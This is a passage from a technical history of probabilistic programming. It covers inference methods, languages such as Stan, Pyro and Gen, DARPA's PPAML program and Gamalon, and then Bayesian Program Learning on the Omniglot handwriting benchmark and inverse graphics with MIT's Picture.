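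However, the copies share a history. With the simplest copying scheme, only about 45 of the original 1,000 runs have any descendants left after 20 flips. Anything the program chose at the start now has at most 45 different values, and that number keeps falling as more data arrive. SMC therefore works well for tracking a moving vehicle, where only the recent past matters much, but less well for learning a fixed quantity from a long series of observations. It also needs useful feedback early. For programs that generate computer graphics, Goodman's group developed a version of SMC that can build the parts of an object in different orders. When computation was limited, its results often scored nearly twice as high as those of MCMC or ordinary SMC.

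### Turning inference into optimization

Variational inference replaces the posterior with something simpler. Someone picks a family of manageable distributions q with adjustable parameters, such as bell curves, and an optimizer adjusts the parameters to bring q as close as possible to the posterior. It does this by raising the left-hand side of

E_q[log P(x, d) − log q(x)] ≤ log P(d)

where E_q is the average over choices x drawn from q. The right-hand side doesn't depend on q, and the gap between the two sides measures how far q is from the posterior. Raising the left-hand side therefore closes the gap.

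Variational inference is often much faster than sampling, but its accuracy is limited by the chosen family of distributions. If the posterior has two separate peaks and q is a single bell curve, the optimizer typically settles on one peak and ignores the other, so the result looks far more certain than it should. More computing time won't fix this error, though it would eventually correct an MCMC estimate.

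Goodman's group turned to variational inference because sampling didn't scale to large amounts of data. But Stanford University conceded that even variational inference "does not scale as well as we would like", because it treats data points individually. If each of a million photographs has its own hidden causes, the optimizer has to adjust a million sets of parameters, and its work on one photograph doesn't make the next one quicker.

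Amortized inference fixes this by training a neural network to do the inference. In the simplest version, the training data comes from running the program. Each run produces an output and the hidden choices behind it, so the network can learn to predict the choices from the output. After training, the network solves a new problem in a single pass. Goodman's group used a more flexible approach, a guide program that resembles the original model but can contain neural networks. An optimizer adjusts the guide until its samples roughly follow the posterior.

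Whether training a network saves time depends on how many problems the user needs to solve. If MCMC takes ten minutes per problem and the network takes a day to train, the network saves time only after 144 problems. A scientist with one dataset would get an answer sooner with MCMC. The network is also reliable only on problems similar to its training data, so it may fail on real data if the model generated unrealistic training data.

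In one of the group's graphics experiments, programs with neural guides reached the same quality up to ten times faster than programs without them. In 2016, Lake and colleagues had hoped for this combination of neural networks and probabilistic programs.

### Church, Stan, Venture, WebPPL and Gen

Church was designed mainly for generality, which made inference slow. It belongs to a line of languages that Pfeffer traced back to a probabilistic version of Lisp from 1997, which was mainly theoretical. Church also has a feature called memoization, which Goodman and colleagues explained with eye colour. A function that picks a colour at random might give Bob blue eyes the first time and brown eyes the second. With memoization, it picks once for each person and reuses the result.

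Stan, which Andrew Gelman, Bob Carpenter and colleagues at Columbia University released in 2012, instead accepts only models whose unknown quantities are continuous. This lets it use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on nearly everything and tune the step size automatically. A Stan user can't search for a program that explains the data, and has to remove any discrete unknowns by algebra. But inference usually works, and Stan often prints a warning when it doesn't. For people with data to analyse, it was probably the best option available.

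*Venture* (Mansinghka, Selsam and Perov, 2014) kept Church's generality and added a second language for describing inference strategies, so users could combine several exact and approximate methods instead of relying on one general procedure. *Probabilistic Programming with Programmable Inference*, by Mansinghka, Schaechtle and colleagues, later developed the idea as an alternative to "rigid black-box inference algorithms". This was a sensible response to slow inference, but it moved away from the original promise, because a user who designs the inference strategy is doing the job the system was meant to do.

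Gen, which Marco Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at MIT published in 2019, is a good compromise. It automates the arithmetic that people easily get wrong, such as the acceptance ratio in MCMC, and lets the user supply the inference strategy, including neural networks that propose good guesses. This saves experts a lot of time, but non-experts still have to come up with a strategy.

WebPPL went further in helping beginners. Goodman and Andreas Stuhlmüller built it in JavaScript to run in a web browser, and based a 2014 summer school class on it. Compiler improvements made it ten to a hundred times faster. After teaching a course with it, Goodman's group added a feature that chooses an inference method automatically by trying a fixed series of options within preset computing limits. Non-experts needed this feature, but often none of the options worked well for hard models.

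### What PPAML produced

PPAML, DARPA's 46-month program, was the largest attempt to fix all this at once. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA releases solicitation for artificial intelligence job to advance machine learning* (2013), domain experts would supply problems, each with a clear way to score the solutions. Other teams would build languages for users of varying skill, design inference engines or do basic research. DARPA wanted the engines to pick the best solver for each query and to run on graphics processors and in the cloud.

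DARPA set five objectives for PPAML: shorter code, faster development, richer models, less need for expertise, and models that combine different domains and tools. None of them required beating neural networks, so the success of deep learning doesn't by itself make the program a failure.

The contracts were large for this field. Charles River Analytics received more than $5.7 million over the 46 months, largely to develop Pfeffer's language Figaro. Goodman's project was at Stanford, and the start-up Gamalon received $7.7 million in DARPA research contracts.

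A talk at the program's July 2014 meeting showed how much performance depended on engineering. Siskind (2014), in *Probabilistic Programming*, compared several ways to run the same small programs, which estimated probabilities by following gradients. One returned 0, 1 or 2 depending on two weighted coin flips, and the task was to find the weights that best explained the outputs 0, 1, 2 and 2. The answers, 1/4 and 1/3, can be worked out by hand in a minute. The alternatives took about 100 to 7,000 times as long as Siskind's own specialized compiler on one set of tests, and up to 166,000 times as long on another. These were toy problems, and Siskind had an interest in the result. Still, even a factor of 100 could decide whether a model was usable, and most users couldn't tell whether the model or the compiler was at fault.

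One of the two challenge problems Pfeffer described was to join tracklets, the short fragments left when a tracking system keeps losing sight of an object. Each tracklet has a list of possible predecessors and successors, with a probability for each. The Figaro program adds one condition, that the predecessor of a tracklet's successor must be the tracklet itself. Inference then works out which tracklets to join. The whole model fits on one slide, and Pfeffer said his team wouldn't have thought of the algorithm without probabilistic programming.

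The other problem was to work out what someone at a computer was doing from events such as opening a Word file or sending an email. There were six possible workflows, such as reviewing a document, and users could switch between them halfway through. Figaro's model tracked the active workflows and used SMC for inference. In a third-party evaluation, it identified over 80% of workflows correctly when they didn't overlap and over 70% when they did. The method from the earlier DARPA program that led to Siri got less than 50% and couldn't handle overlapping workflows. Figaro's model was clearly more accurate and was simple to describe, but the comparison was with an older method, so we can't infer much about how a neural network would have done on the same events.

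Stanford's project ran from November 2013 to August 2018, and its best-known speed-up was for MCMC. The simplest way to test a proposed change to one random choice is to rerun the whole program, so testing one change in a model with 10,000 choices means repeating all 10,000. A technique called C3 restarts the program at the point of the change and reuses stored results wherever the change makes no difference. Stanford University reported that this made each proposal 20 to 100 times faster on several common models. In some cases, the time per proposal stopped growing with the size of the model. On a more complex graphics task, the speed-up was nearly tenfold.

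These are large gains, but C3 makes each step faster without reducing the number of steps needed, so a chain can still get stuck on the wrong explanation.

Some of the project's most solid results had little to do with machine learning. Alex Aiken and colleagues used MCMC to search for faster versions of machine code and formally checked that the new code was correct. The median speed-up was 25% on 13 string-handling functions in Google's Native Client, part of the Chrome browser.

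After almost five years of work, the final report still describes the main goal much as a proposal would. It begins and ends by stating that probabilistic programming "holds the promise" of letting non-experts build sophisticated AI, and adds that this still needs breakthroughs in efficient inference.

### Uber, PyTorch and Pyro

By the end of the project, Goodman's group had largely moved from sampling to optimization. Variational inference and neural guides depend on fast operations on large arrays of numbers, and WebPPL ran on JavaScript, which was bad at these. The group tried to connect WebPPL to Torch, a deep-learning library, but passing data back and forth took as much time as the faster arithmetic saved. So they started again in Python with Uber AI Labs, building Pyro on top of PyTorch, Facebook's deep-learning library. Uber released Pyro in November 2017.

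Uber, a ride-hailing company, had senior people who already believed in this approach and many problems, such as predicting demand, in which uncertainty matters. In December 2016 it had bought Geometric Intelligence, a New York start-up with about 15 employees that aimed to learn from less data than deep learning needed, and turned it into Uber AI Labs. The start-up's founders included Gary Marcus, a critic of deep learning, and Zoubin Ghahramani, who had written in *Nature* that probabilistic programming could prove revolutionary. Marcus left the lab within months, while Ghahramani became Uber's chief scientist.

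Uber closed the lab in May 2020, during its pandemic layoffs. Pyro survived because it was open source and Uber had already handed it to the Linux Foundation. In 2022 the Pyro developer Fritz Obermeyer and colleagues used it to analyse 6.4 million coronavirus genomes and estimate which mutations helped the virus spread. Few people in 2013 would have expected a Bayesian model to handle a dataset that large.

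Pyro, probably the most successful software to come out of PPAML, runs on tools that other people built for neural networks. Deep learning had attracted the money and engineers to make gradients and graphics processors easy to use, and probabilistic programming became more practical by using those tools.

### Gamalon's hundredfold claim

Gamalon made much bolder claims. Its founder, Ben Vigoda, had started Lyric Semiconductor, which designed chips for probability calculations and which Analog Devices bought in 2011. According to Feldman (2017), in *Startup Unveils Machine Learning Products Based on Novel Approach to AI*, Gamalon emerged from secrecy in February 2017 with a technique called Bayesian Program Synthesis. The company said that the technique performed machine-learning tasks 100 times faster than conventional deep learning, and more accurately, and that a laptop could build a model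 in minutes from a handful of examples.

Gamalon's first products cleaned up business data. In an example from the company's slides (Gamalon, 2020), a company looking for "Diet Coke 12oz 24 Cans" in its records might find "DT COKE REG 12 FL OZ CSE" and "COKE DT 12OZ 6PK", and has to decide which of them is the same product. According to the slides, the usual process of matching software and several rounds of human review takes nine months and costs $4 million for ten million items. A structured model suits this task because a person can write down the rules for abbreviations and package sizes, and a few examples can show which rules a particular supplier uses.

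It is less clear what the factor of 100 measured. Feldman reported it as speed. The Christian Science Monitor's *Startup pairs man with machine to crack the 'black box'* described a 100-fold gain in efficiency over Google's TensorFlow "in at least some cases". TensorFlow is a library for building networks, so the result depends heavily on which network someone builds with it. Digital Trends' *Artificial intelligence is expected to get smarter much faster thanks to Gamalon* described a demonstration with sketches, in which Gamalon compared its system with Google's drawing game "Quick, Draw!". A model that starts with the right assumptions will easily beat a network that starts with none, but it may lose that advantage on tasks where nobody knows the right assumptions. Brenden Lake, whose own model learned characters from single examples, told the Monitor that the method was interesting "but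 difficult to assess without knowing the details".

Vigoda's forecasts came closer to predicting the displacement of deep learning than almost any others from the period. Feldman paraphrased Vigoda as expecting the approach to eventually replace brute-force neural networks, but Vigoda told the Monitor that it was "not an either-or", since Bayesian programs could sit on top of neural networks. Vigoda also said that experts who tried the system felt that Bayesian programming would be "the unified engineering practice" for complex machine learning within five years. The five years ended in early 2022 without this happening.

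Investors were convinced for a while. Xconomy's *Intel Leads $20M Investment in Transparent A.I. Startup Gamalon* reported a $20 million funding round in 2018, which brought the company's total funding to $32 million, including government money. By then Gamalon had changed its product to "Idea Learning", which read large volumes of customer messages and sorted them by meaning.

The company later moved to chatbots for business websites. Gamalon's *Creating the conversational web* promised that its chatbot would instantly answer at least 80% of sales and support questions. Marketing staff with no training in statistics could open the system's store of knowledge, see what it contained and correct it by typing in a field. This was an advantage of explicit structure. But the chatbot only had to know one company's products, and the same post presented it as an alternative to general AI.

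Kanda Software's *Kanda Teams Up With Gamalon to Accelerate the Future of Conversational AI* (March 2022) still promoted the chatbot as a way to win more customers. It is unclear what happened to Gamalon after that. In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a neural network that could hold a conversation on almost any topic.

### Who uses these languages now

In 2026 the main users of probabilistic programming are people who already know some statistics. Researchers use Stan and the Python library PyMC to analyse clinical trials, elections and epidemics. Their datasets are often small, and they need to know how uncertain the answer is. In 2019 Stanford University already described Bayesian data analysis as one of the most useful and most used applications of these languages. Cognitive scientists, the other established group, use WebPPL to model how people reason, and universities teach with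 it.

Usage figures are scarce. In early 2019 Pyro had almost 5,000 stars on GitHub and nearly a dozen outside contributors, and the main WebPPL publication had more than 80 citations. TensorFlow had over 100,000 stars at the time. A star is only a bookmark, so these figures measure interest more than use, but a twentyfold difference in stars probably means that TensorFlow was also used much more than Pyro.

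Some researchers still have much larger ambitions. An event announcement from the National Institute of Informatics (2026) in Tokyo describes a "scaling roadmap" for probabilistic programming, modelled on the growth of neural networks. According to the announcement, MIT's open-source languages have beaten machine learning in several application areas since 2019. Engineers would write part of each program, the system would learn part from data, and another part would come from descriptions in ordinary language. If using such descriptions works well, it could make probabilistic programming more accessible to non-experts than anything in PPAML did.

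As of late 2026, the claim that probabilistic languages would open machine learning to non-experts has failed. The best evidence for it is an Army logistics project that Pfeffer described in a 2019 talk. He said that people new to Figaro quickly built a working model of terrain and water, but they may have been experienced engineers. In the same talk, he listed the number of algorithms to choose from and configure as a "barrier to entry for non-ML expert users". His group had automated part of the choice by splitting a model into pieces and picking a method for each. On a medical-diagnosis benchmark, this was much faster than exact inference and much more accurate than a quick approximation, but it chose between only two methods.

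DARPA's other hope, to make experts more productive, was better fulfilled. A statistician can now often fit a new model in an afternoon, whereas Ghahramani had described months of work on the inference alone. Slow inference can't be the whole reason that non-experts stayed away, because even with instant inference, somebody has to write the model. That requires knowing how the data arise and putting numbers on that process. Even the corner kick example, with one player, one cross and one goalkeeper, needs seven probabilities. Most people who want a machine to sort their email or recognise their products have no such model in mind, and they don't need one to use a neural network.

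## Learning a handwritten character from one example

Handwriting suits structured Bayesian models unusually well because everyone knows roughly how it is produced, by moving a pen across a page. Bayesian Program Learning (BPL) relies on this knowledge and was probably the best evidence the Bayesian side had.

In *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (2015), Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum tested BPL on Omniglot, a dataset they had collected. It contains 20 drawings of each of 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets, including real scripts such as Hebrew and Korean and a few invented ones, such as the alphabet from the television series *Futurama*. Online workers copied the characters with a mouse or trackpad, and the web page recorded how they drew each one as well as the finished image.

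The dataset came with five tasks. Given one example of a new character, a model should recognise another example, divide the character into strokes, and draw new examples. It should also invent characters, both for a given alphabet and without one. The Omniglot challenge is for a single model to do all five at a human level.

### From pen strokes to pixels

BPL generates a character in three stages. It first creates a character type, which is an abstract plan for drawing a character such as T. It then produces a token, which is one particular execution of that plan, and turns the token into an image.

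A type consists of strokes and the relations between them. A stroke lasts from the moment the pen touches the paper until it lifts. Brief pauses divide it into sub-strokes, so an L drawn without lifting the pen is one stroke with two sub-strokes. The relation determines where a stroke begins, which can be at the start of an earlier stroke, at its end, somewhere along it, or in a place that has nothing to do with the other strokes. A simplified type for T would be:

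```
stroke 1: a horizontal line, starting near the top left
stroke 2: a vertical line, starting halfway along stroke 1
```

To produce a token, BPL adds motor noise. It slightly changes the shape and size of each curve and the point where one stroke meets another, then rescales and shifts the whole drawing. The last stage lays ink along the pen's path and gives each pixel in a 105-by-105 grid a probability of being black.

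With ψ for the type, θ for a token and I for an image, the joint probability of a type and M drawings of it is

P(ψ, θ₁…θ_M, I₁…I_M) = P(ψ) × ∏ₘ P(θₘ | ψ) P(Iₘ | θₘ)

The prior P(ψ) is higher for characters made of common curves in common arrangements. P(θ | ψ) is high if the drawing stays close to the plan, and P(I | θ) is high if the ink covers the right pixels. All M drawings share the same ψ, so whatever BPL infers about the type from one drawing also applies to the next.

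### Finding the strokes in an image

To learn a new character, BPL has to infer the strokes from the image alone. Lake and colleagues found that ordinary MCMC was slow at this and tended to get stuck on one interpretation, so they wrote a special search procedure instead.

The procedure thins the ink to a skeleton one pixel wide and marks the points where lines end or fork. An imaginary pen then travels along the skeleton at random until it has covered every line. At a fork, the pen is more likely to go straight on than to turn. Lifting the pen carries the same penalty as a 45-degree turn, and retracing a line carries the same penalty as a 90-degree turn. Repeating this gives up to 150 parses, or ways to divide the character into ordered strokes. The procedure then splits the strokes into sub-strokes, scores each parse under the model, and adjusts the best few until they fit the pixels closely.

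To compare a new image with an example, BPL takes its five best parses of the example and bends each one to fit the new image as well as possible. The score is

log P(I_new | I_example) ≈ log Σₖ wₖ max_θ P(I_new | θ) P(θ | ψₖ)

where wₖ is the posterior weight of parse k. The first probability rewards a good fit, and the second penalises any bending that goes beyond normal variation in handwriting. A parse of one T needs only small changes to fit another T. To fit an L, the horizontal line would have to move to the bottom, which is far too large a change to be motor noise. In an example from the paper, the matching image scored −646 and two other images scored −1,276 and −1,794. Because these are logarithms, even the better of the two wrong answers is vastly less probable.

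BPL also makes the comparison in reverse, by adjusting parses of the new image to fit the example, and combines the two scores. The reverse comparison would add nothing if inference were exact, but it helped in pilot tests because the search is only approximate.

### What BPL knew in advance

Lake and colleagues trained BPL on 964 characters from 30 alphabets, including Latin, Greek and Korean, and kept the other 20 alphabets for testing. The table separates what they built into BPL from what it learned.

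| Part of the model | Built in | Learned from 30 alphabets |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-strokes | Each is a smooth curve with five control points | A library of 1,250 common curves, and which ones tend to follow each other |
| Strokes | Each runs from pen down to pen up | How many a character has, how many sub-strokes each has, and where they start |
| Relations | The four types | How common each type is; half of all strokes start along an earlier one |
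| Motor noise | Shape, size and junctions vary between drawings | How much they vary |
| Image | Ink follows the pen, with some blur and stray pixels | The thickness of the ink, and how much drawings differ in size and position |

The library came from about 55,000 recorded sub-strokes. The neural networks trained on images of the same characters but not on these recordings of pen movements, so some of BPL's advantage may come from better data. But an ordinary image classifier has no obvious way to use pen movements.

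### The 2015 results

For the classification test, Lake and colleagues chose 20 characters from each of ten new alphabets. Each question required matching a drawing of one character to the same character in a set of 20 drawings by someone else. All 20 came from the same alphabet, so many looked alike. Guessing would be wrong 95% of the time.

BPL got 3.3% of the 400 questions wrong, or about 13. Forty people, who answered ten questions each, got 4.5% wrong, or about 18. The difference is too small to show that BPL was better than people, especially as the people answered quickly and earned nothing extra for accuracy. A simple convolutional network got 13.5% wrong. A Siamese network, which runs two images through identical networks and judges whether they show the same character, got 8.0% wrong after training on many distorted copies of the drawings.

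With only five training alphabets, the gap was much larger. BPL's error was 4.3% with one set of five and 4.0% with another, while the simple network's rose to 24.0% and 22.3%.

Lake and colleagues also disabled parts of BPL to find out which ones mattered. The error rose to 14.0% when they allowed only one continuous stroke per character, and to 11.0% when they tripled the motor noise. But it stayed almost the same, at 3.5%, when they removed the library of curves, the learned starting positions and every relation between strokes. They concluded that a looser notion of parts may be enough for classification. Much of the structure in BPL's programs was therefore unnecessary for its best-known result.

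The other four tasks used visual Turing tests, in which people look at drawings by humans and by a machine and guess which are the machine's. A score of 50% is chance, and 100% means the judges always guess right. In the main test, each judge saw a new character and two grids of nine examples, one drawn by nine people and the other by BPL. On average the judges picked out BPL's grid 52% of the time, and only 3 of 48 did reliably better than chance. Judges identified the machine's drawings more often when the model had too much motor noise (80%) or used only one stroke per character (65%).

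To test parsing, Lake and colleagues showed judges films of a person and BPL drawing the same character, which revealed the order and direction of BPL's strokes. The judges correctly identified BPL's drawing 59% of the time. They scored 49% on characters invented for a given alphabet and 51% on characters invented freely.

These tests were less demanding than they sound. The people drew with a mouse or trackpad and had only three seconds to invent each new character. Lake and colleagues set the sizes of BPL's new examples by hand to match the human ones. They also changed the weights of the parses, because BPL would otherwise have used the same parse nearly every time. The alphabet test had a more serious weakness, because the judges still scored 49% when Lake and colleagues assigned BPL's characters to the wrong alphabets. The test therefore showed that BPL can invent plausible characters,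 but not that it can match a style. A separate experiment on sorting characters by alphabet did suggest that BPL captured style about as well as people did.

### Meta-learning networks and an easier test

Omniglot soon became popular in machine learning, mostly for classification. The most successful new methods used meta-learning, with thousands of small practice tests built from the training characters.

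Matching networks convert every image into a list of numbers and compare the list for a new image with the lists for the examples. Prototypical networks average the lists for each character and pick the character with the nearest average. With one example per character there is nothing to average, so the two methods differ only in how they measure distance. Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML) trains a network's starting weights so that a few steps of gradient descent are enough to learn new characters.

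These methods reached error rates of 6.2%, 4.0% and 4.2%, which look about as good as people's. But *The Omniglot challenge* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2019), a progress report on the benchmark, pointed out that the test had become easier. The characters in each question now came from different alphabets. The networks also trained on 40 alphabets instead of 30, and on copies of each character rotated by 90, 180 and 270 degrees, which counted as new characters and brought the total to 4,800.

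The choice of alphabets alone makes a large difference to the error rate. *Abstracted Gaussian Prototypes for 'True' One-Shot Concept Learning* (Zou and Kurtz, 2024) presents a system with no training on other characters. Its error was 15.8% when the 20 characters could come from any alphabet and 29.0% when they all came from the same one.

Lake and colleagues retrained a prototypical network on the original task, and its error was 13.7%, about the same as that of the simple network from 2015. With five training alphabets, its error was about 30%. They were testing a rival to their own model and mostly used the network's default settings, so a specialist might have achieved a lower error. Still, the variational homoencoder, a generative network, also had a higher error on the original task, 18.7% compared with 4.8% on the easier test.

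| Model | Original test, 30 alphabets | Original test, 5 alphabets | Original test, with rotated or distorted training images | Different alphabets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | at most 4.5% | | | |
| BPL | 3.3% | 4.0–4.3% | | |
| Simple convolutional network | 13.5% | 22.3–24.0% | | |
| Siamese network | | | 8.0% | |
| Matching network | | | | 6.2% |
| MAML | | | | 4.2% |
| Prototypical network | 13.7% | 29.3–30.8% | 6.0% | 4.0% |
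| Attentive recurrent comparator | | | 1.5% | 2.5% |

BPL's error is 3.3% in the progress report's table and main text but 4.5% in its discussion. In the 2015 paper, BPL's error is 3.3% and people's is 4.5%, so the discussion probably contains the human figure by mistake.

The most important result in the table is the 1.5% error of the attentive recurrent comparator, a network that compares two images by alternating between them. On the harder, within-alphabet test, it made fewer than half as many mistakes as BPL. Its training set included rotated and distorted images, and Lake and colleagues objected that people manage with one or a few alphabets. This is a good objection if the aim is to explain human learning, but rotating a drawing adds no new information about handwriting. The network therefore outperformed BPL using images of the same 964 characters, without pen recordings or built-in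 knowledge of strokes.

The best neural result in the progress report on the original training set, without such additions, was an error rate of 7.3%. It came from the recursive cortical network, which has more built-in structure than most neural networks. No new model had attempted all five tasks.

### Results since 2019

Feinman and Lake (2020), in *Learning Task-General Representations with Generative Neuro-Symbolic Modeling*, combined the two approaches. Their program still drew one stroke after another, but neural networks determined where each stroke started, what shape it had and when the character was finished, based on the drawing so far. BPL had assumed that strokes were largely independent, so characters sampled from its basic prior looked too simple. The new model also had no built-in list of relations. It had an error rate of 5.7% on the original classification test, and Feinman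 and Lake tested it on three more of the five tasks. Its strokes sometimes joined up sloppily, and its drawings are hard to compare with BPL's because Feinman and Lake ran no visual Turing tests.

Later models did not need pen recordings. Liang, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2022), in *Drawing out of Distribution with Neuro-Symbolic Generative Models*, kept the assumption that drawings consist of strokes but trained their model on images alone, using amortized inference. After training only on handwritten digits, the model could redraw Omniglot characters and doodles stroke by stroke. When Liang and colleagues replaced the component that draws curves with an ordinary neural network, strokes became blurred or went missing. This is good evidence that built-in strokes help a model handle unfamiliar drawings. They tested the model on three of the five Omniglot tasks. The drawing agent in *Character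 Generation through Self-Supervised Vectorization* (2022), which also draws in strokes, covers parsing and all three kinds of generation.

Diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image by removing the noise in small steps, have no built-in representation of strokes. In *Diffusion Models as Artists*, Boutin, Fel and colleagues (2023) compared them with older generative networks on drawing new examples of a character. They used two other networks to measure how recognisable and how varied the drawings were, and diffusion models came closest to people on both measures. But this was an easier version of the task, because the training set included every alphabet and left out only three characters from each. The human drawings in Omniglot are also copies, so they vary less than free drawings would.

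On sketches of everyday objects, Boutin and colleagues still found a gap between diffusion models and people. A year later, Boutin, Mukherji and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Representation Matters*, called it "almost closed". One of the most effective changes was to add the training objective of prototypical networks, which places drawings of the same thing close together in the model's internal representation. This objective is an inductive bias, but a very general one that contains no information about pens. The models needed a lot of data. They trained on 275,000 sketches (500 in each of 550 categories), compared with about 19,000 drawings for BPL.

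Zou and Kurtz's system casts some doubt on visual Turing tests as a measure of understanding. It represents a character as up to ten overlapping blobs of ink, trains a small network on variations of them, and thins the results into lines. It gets 29% of the within-alphabet questions wrong, yet 20 judges picked out its drawings only 52.3% of the time on average across the three generation tasks. Evidently a machine can fool people in a small test of this kind without modeling how a hand moves.

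The newest models tested are vision-language models, which are language models that also accept images. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) showed them pairs of Omniglot characters and asked whether the second could be a rotated copy of the first. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 76.9% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was right 75.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Gemini almost never mistook a different character for a rotated copy, but it missed 45% of the rotated copies. On photographs, with a different set of rotations, the two models scored 92.7% and 99.5% respectively.

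Qiu and colleagues concluded that the models rely more on familiarity with what they see than on its geometry. That may be true of objects, but it explains the results for letters less well, because both models did worse on handwritten English letters (about 68%) than on Omniglot's mostly obscure scripts. Newer models may do better. Recognising a rotated copy is also a different task from recognising a character in another person's handwriting. No one seems to have published a vision-language model's score on the original 20-way test, and such a score would be hard to interpret because Omniglot has been online since 2015 and is probably in the training data.

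Some recent networks learn new symbols from a few examples in their input. *Classifying the Unknown* (Simon, Mocaer and colleagues, 2025) presents Rosetta, a network for reading documents that can classify sequences of symbols from scripts outside its training set without retraining. This is a practical use of one-shot recognition, and it relies on in-context learning rather than a model of pen strokes.

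### Why BPL stayed with handwriting

Lake and colleagues planned to extend BPL to speech with a program that would combine phonemes into syllables and syllables into words. They already had a prototype that captured some of the ways English speakers learn Japanese words, but it lacked a causal model of how the mouth produces sounds. Five years later, Feinman and Lake's extension to three-dimensional objects was still a proposal.

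Inference was one obstacle to extending the model beyond characters. Its search procedure thins lines of ink and moves a pen along them, so it can't be used on sounds or chairs. Each new kind of data would need its own procedure, and the general alternative, MCMC, had already proved too slow for characters. The same problem held back probabilistic programming languages.

Data were another obstacle. Omniglot records how people made each drawing, but photographs of chairs don't come with a record of how the chairs were built. Later models learned strokes from images alone, but they relied heavily on neural networks.

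Someone also has to choose the parts and relations. Botvinick and colleagues had argued that few subjects are as easy to model by hand as pen strokes. Feinman and Lake largely agreed, writing that such models require "significant domain knowledge" and make systematic errors when their assumptions are wrong. *Towards a universal language of concepts* (2026), a survey of models of concept learning, describes the trade-off in a robot system whose programs consist of instructions such as "grab_object()". Such a specialised language makes the right program easier to find but is more rigid and less general.

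Meta-learning networks avoided most of these difficulties. Matching networks, for example, worked on three datasets, and adding a fourth required only labelled images, not a theory of how they were produced. Lake and colleagues criticised this as breadth at the expense of depth, because each network could do only one task. But most applications need recognition, and a method that transfers easily will attract more users than one that performs five tasks only on handwriting. Programs for drawing characters remain in use mainly in research on writing itself. *Bridging Vision, Language, and Mathematics* (2025), for instance, reconstructs pictographic characters from images as mathematical curves.

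### Does one-shot learning need built-in structure?

In 2015 Lake and colleagues wrote that compositionality, causality and learning to learn "will be critical" for machines that learn concepts as people do. They thought neural networks might meet the challenge by adopting these principles. In 2019 they still thought causal and compositional components were key to solving all five tasks, but added "whether learned or built in".

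That stronger claim is false for recognition. The attentive recurrent comparator, which has no built-in strokes, made fewer mistakes than BPL, and BPL did almost as well without its relations and library of curves.

BPL's advantage over neural networks holds up better when training data are scarce. When trained on only five alphabets, BPL still had an error rate near 4%, while the two networks that Lake and colleagues retrained were wrong on more than a fifth of the questions. No later network appears to have matched BPL from the same five alphabets. However, this may not be the fairest comparison with people, who may know only one or two alphabets but have spent years looking at other things. A network already trained on a huge collection of images is in a similar position.

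It is still an open question whether the full set of five tasks requires built-in structure. Parsing requires a model to produce strokes, but it could learn this from examples. Diffusion models draw convincing new characters without built-in strokes, though mostly under easier conditions. No single network without such structure seems to have done all five tasks at a human level, but it is unclear how many researchers have seriously tried, since most were interested only in classification. The evidence best fits the view that built-in structure substitutes for training data.

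## Recovering scenes by running graphics programs in reverse

A graphics program takes a description of a scene, including the shapes, the lights and the position of the camera, and calculates an image. Inverse graphics starts with the image and looks for the description. An inverse graphics program renders a candidate scene, compares the result with the real image, revises the scene and repeats. In Bayesian terms, the scene is the hypothesis and the image is the data.

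According to MIT News, the idea dates from the early days of AI, when MIT graduate student Larry Roberts and others argued that recovering shapes from an image was graphics in reverse. The reverse direction is much harder because different scenes can produce the same image. A pink patch in a photograph could be a white wall in pink light or a pink wall in white light. The image alone isn't enough to determine which, so the model needs a prior.

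Mansinghka, Kulkarni and Perov (2013), in *Approximate Bayesian Image Interpretation using Generative Probabilistic Graphics Programs*, wrote that inverse graphics had "proved difficult to directly implement". They interpreted some real images with programs of under 20 lines of probabilistic code. But their inference method changed one random choice at a time, which limited them to simple scenes with few unknowns. The follow-up was Picture, the MIT language for computer vision.

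### How Picture fits a face

In *Picture* (2015), Kulkarni, Kohli and colleagues printed their program for faces, which is about two dozen lines long. It divides a face into nose, eyes, outline and lips, and gives each part a shape and a texture, making eight components. For each component, the program draws 99 random numbers that determine how it differs from the average face. The program also picks positions for the camera and the light, bringing the total to about 800 unknown numbers.

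A renderer turns these numbers into an image. With no photograph to match, the program simply produces random faces.

Next, Picture compares the rendered face with the photograph. Comparing pixels works poorly unless the rendering is almost photorealistic, so Picture can also compare more abstract features. For faces, Kulkarni and colleagues took the features from a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, which means that Picture already relied on deep learning in 2015. If S is the scene, I the photograph and ν the function that extracts the features, then, leaving out the settings for how much mismatch to tolerate,

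P(S | I) ∝ P(S) × P(ν(I) | ν(render(S)))

The last step is to revise the guess by MCMC. Changing one of 800 numbers at a time is slow because the right value of each depends on the others. Kulkarni and colleagues therefore changed many at once, using

S′ = √(1 − α²) S + αθ

where θ is a fresh set of random numbers from the prior and α is a random number between −1 and 1. If α is close to zero, the new face is almost the same as the old one. The squares of the two coefficients add up to one, so blending two faces from the prior gives another face that is typical of the prior. The prior then cancels out of the acceptance rule, and only the match with the photograph matters.

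Even so, a chain that starts from a random face wastes a lot of time. Picture shortens the search by running the program 100,000 times in advance and storing each random face with its features. Given a photograph, it looks up the stored faces with the most similar features and proposes variations on them. Kulkarni and colleagues used these learned proposals for a tenth of the steps and found that inference became faster and more accurate. They described the technique as arguably Picture's most important innovation in inference. It is a simple form of amortized inference that uses stored examples instead of a neural network.

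The face program is short, at under 50 lines according to MIT News, but it relies on a graphics engine, a pretrained neural network and a statistical model of faces that other researchers had built from laser scans. According to Vice's *Is Probabilistic Programming the Future of Computer Graphics?*, Kulkarni considered the revival of inverse graphics the real achievement and the number of lines incidental.

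### Three tasks and their baselines

MIT News counted four vision problems, but the paper describes experiments on three.

| Task | Test images | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face shape and texture | Renderings of new laser-scanned faces | Picture without learned proposals | Faster and more accurate inference |
| Body pose | About 50 photographs, some with much of the body hidden | A deformable parts model, which finds body parts in the flat image | Lower average error; MIT News put the reduction at 50 to 80% |
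| Shape of symmetrical objects | Photographs of objects with widely varying shapes | SIRFS, a general method for recovering shape from shading | Lower error on both measures |

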